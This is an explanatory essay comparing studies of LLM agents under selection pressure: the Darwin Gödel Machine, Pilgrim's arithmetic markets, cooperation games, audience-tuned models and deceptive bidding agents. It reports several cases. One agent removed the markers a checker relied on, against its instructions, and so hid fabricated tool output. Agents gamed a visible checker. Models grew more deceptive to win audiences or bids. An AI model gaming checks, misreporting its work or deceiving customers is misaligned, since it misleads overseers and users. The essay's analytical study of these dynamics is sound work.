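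In one control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, and improvement soon tapered off. In another, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change made later progress harder. The archive avoided this problem. The winning SWE-bench lineage included two agents that scored worse than their parents, much as some of Avida's programs passed through a harmful mutation on the way to EQU.

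Selecting agents by score also made some of the progress look larger than it was. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during selection, but only 30.7% of the full test. An agent can score highest partly because it happens to suit the tasks in a small sample.

In a separate experiment, the measure itself failed. The language model sometimes made up a tool's output instead of using the tool, and in one case it listed six passing tests that had never run. Zhang and colleagues bred agents to avoid doing this. Their code added special markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool, and a checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where any marker had to be fake.

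One agent actually reduced false tool use and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker could not detect its false tool use. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the project, the researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change.

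The agent may not have meant to cheat. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from it, and a comment in the new code describes the change only as a switch to a structured format. But a high score raises an agent's chance of becoming a parent whether it cheated or made a careless change. The researchers also found that agents gamed the measure more often when they could see the checker.

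People kept control over reproduction throughout, because agents couldn't change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive. Other projects change some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

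### Pilgrim's arithmetic markets

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published an experiment that resembled a market more than a breeding programme. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In every round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

The starting prompts were variations on a two-sentence instruction that described an arithmetic service and told the agent to submit a number. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers fined agents 500 for a wrong answer in one market and charged them 1 unit per token of output in the other. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced by a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one used by the five most profitable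 agents.

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units per round in the accuracy market (100 − 0.63 × 500), while an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 in the token market. Either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, agents needed 80% accuracy in the accuracy market or no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market.

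In the control group, there were no payments. Every round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
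| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The token market did not select for accuracy directly, so the collapse in accuracy there was a correlated response. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 overall and almost as strong in the control group, at 0.78, so the link came from the model rather than from selection.

Accuracy in the control group rose from 38% to 67%, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests but was large enough to matter. Claude may have tended to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrote them. If so, selection caused only part of the accuracy market's rise to 94%. That market finished 27 percentage points above the control group, a difference equal to about half of the market's total gain. In the token market, selection apparently overcame the tendency toward more careful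 prompts, and accuracy finished 57 points below the control group's.

The researchers say selection caused accuracy to rise in one market, and accuracy and token use to fall in the other. They don't make this claim about the rise to 443 tokens, because the control group reached 383 and the difference could be due to chance.

The final prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". Those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory".

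Family trees show that the token market selected strongly. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control group even though it replaced agents at about the same rate. The token market replaced only about 49 agents per run, or about two and a half times the whole population. The accuracy market's population changed dramatically even though it replaced only about 19 agents per run, less than one full population.

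### Why the agents could not have been scheming

An agent schemes when it pursues a goal while hiding it from the people who oversee it. Pilgrim's agents had no way to scheme about the market, because nobody told them how payment worked or that they could go bankrupt. They also had no memory of earlier rounds, never learned whether an answer was right and couldn't communicate with each other.

The researchers also didn't tell the model that rewrote the prompts about the market or why a prompt had succeeded. They gave it a successful agent's prompt and made the same request for a variation in all three conditions. The payment rule affected the population only by influencing which agents went bankrupt and which left copies.

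The silent calculators resemble the selfish AI that Hendrycks predicted, because their habits helped their prompts spread and harmed anyone who needed correct answers. But no agent had to pursue its own interests, just as the flattering assistant did not have to want to survive. Checking the agents' answers would have exposed the problem immediately, but looking for hostile plans in their reasoning would not have.

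### Learning to cooperate across generations

Other experiments did tell agents what they were competing for. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents started with 10 units each and played a donation game for 12 rounds. Each recipient received twice what the donor gave up. If everyone gave, the group became richer, but an agent that never gave could still collect from the others.

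After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own before the next game. This repeated for ten generations. No two agents met more than once, so a donor couldn't expect the recipient to return the favour, but it could see how the recipient had treated others.

The results depended on the language model and also varied between runs of the same model. Agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet donated more over the generations and developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish agents that didn't give. Donations did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they declined with GPT-4o. These models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

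In a population that rewards individual wealth, selection tends to favour agents that take without giving, unless others refuse to help them. The decline with GPT-4o fits this pattern. The increase with Claude is harder to explain by selection alone, because new agents could learn from the survivors and plan. They had been told to maximise their wealth and that the best-performing half would survive. Vallinder and Hughes also had no control group without selection, so some of the change may have come from how each model rewrites strategies.

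### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition without a population of agents. They had a language model write two sales pitches for the same product, showed both to 20 customers simulated by a language model, and fine-tuned the first model on the more popular pitch. They did the same for election messages and social media posts, using the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

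One version of the training also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. This table shows how often an automated check found harmful content before and after that training.

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
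| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to remain truthful. El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate went from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate on the same task fell.

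The link between winning and deception was also inconsistent. Qwen's false claims about products increased by about 40%, but its pitches won only half a percentage point more often than expected in an even contest, so the increase was hardly a trade-off for success. Llama's training did make its product descriptions more appealing to people, who preferred the new ones to the old ones in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

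All these changes came from training, and no model was copied more than another. The audience's choices determined which examples the model learned from, and gradient descent changed its weights.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented business situations. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, which compared those claims with the profiles.

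After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. Among agents that had no instruction for or against deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48% after the revision. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 36–64% to 48–78%.

The agents already said something false in 84–94% of sessions before any revision, so not all of this deception came from competition. The results also don't prove that the extra lies caused the extra wins, since a revised bid can be clearer or better suited to the client.

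Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Testing this would require putting a few honest agents into a mostly deceptive population and letting successful agents leave copies. In their experiment, agents were not copied, and each changed only once, by revising itself.

Gemini agents instructed to favour honest strategies won every bid, but the automated auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their instructions freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as the number of deceptive claims. Either the instruction failed to make these agents honest or the auditor misclassified forceful claims as false.

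The studies therefore describe several different processes, even though their titles and abstracts often speak of evolution or competition.

| Study | What changed | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents' code | Self-revision followed by selection on a score |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A population's system prompts | Selection among rewritten copies |
| Vallinder and Hughes | A population's strategies | Selection combined with learning from survivors |
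| El and Zou | One model's weights | Training on popular messages |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions | Self-revision |

How to prevent a change in behavior depends on the process that produces it. A developer could stop the changes El and Zou saw by removing false messages from the training data, and could stop an agent from revising itself by making its instructions read-only. Neither measure would help in Pilgrim's token market, where agents didn't learn and didn't edit their own prompts. There, the developer would have to change the payment rule or the rule for choosing parents.

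### From laboratory populations to real markets

Pilgrim's experiment is good evidence that selection can make a population of agents worse at its job without anyone intending it. The effect was consistent, with every run in the token market ending less accurate than every run in the accuracy market. But the researchers picked a task with a known link between tokens and accuracy, used one model, and adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. The experiment doesn't show how often such links occur elsewhere.

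The link between an answer's length and its accuracy can also disappear. With a calculator, the agents could have given short answers that were as accurate as long ones, and charging for tokens might have done little harm. A developer who knows about a harmful link can sometimes remove it instead of changing the market.

Chance has a large effect in populations of 20. In Pilgrim's control group, only about seven of the 20 founding lines survived to the end, even though no line had an advantage over the others. A real market may have millions of agents, so rare variants would have more chances to arise and small advantages would matter more. It would also have many kinds of customer, which could keep careful agents in use alongside cheap ones.

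The largest difference from real markets is that the researchers arranged the copying, automatically replacing each bankrupt agent with a successful prompt. Companies usually keep their prompts private, so a rival may be able to imitate only what a product appears to do. An unsuccessful company may also fix its agent without copying anyone. None of the experiments tested whether agents would arrange their own reproduction, so they are evidence about drift from an intended function, not about escape from human control.

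A study of real markets would first have to establish that copying happens. It would need records of which prompts, code or models came from which earlier ones, and how many new deployments each version led to. It would also need independent checks of qualities that customers don't pay for, because sales figures alone would have made Pilgrim's silent calculators look successful.

Researchers would then have to separate selection from other changes. Suppose half of the agents in a market make errors in 4% of tasks and the other half in 6%. If the worse half has a relative fitness of 1.2 and the better half 0.8, selection raises the average error rate from 5% to 5.2%. If the average instead rises to 8%, selection explains only 0.2 of the 3 percentage points. The rest must have come from changes within the lineages, such as a bad model update or agents rewriting their own instructions. The Price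 equation separates these two contributions, which can't be distinguished from the starting and final averages alone.

The study would also have to measure how often customers notice mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that charged for both tokens and errors, but their averages allow a rough calculation. A careful agent with 94% accuracy uses 443 tokens per answer, while a terse one with 10% accuracy uses 160. The careful agent thus uses 283 more tokens per answer but makes 0.84 fewer errors. At 1 unit per token, it is more profitable when each error costs more than about 337 units. If customers check only one answer in ten, the penalty for each error they find has to exceed about 3,370 units. In a real market, that penalty might be a refund or a lost customer, and its size would help determine which agents spread.
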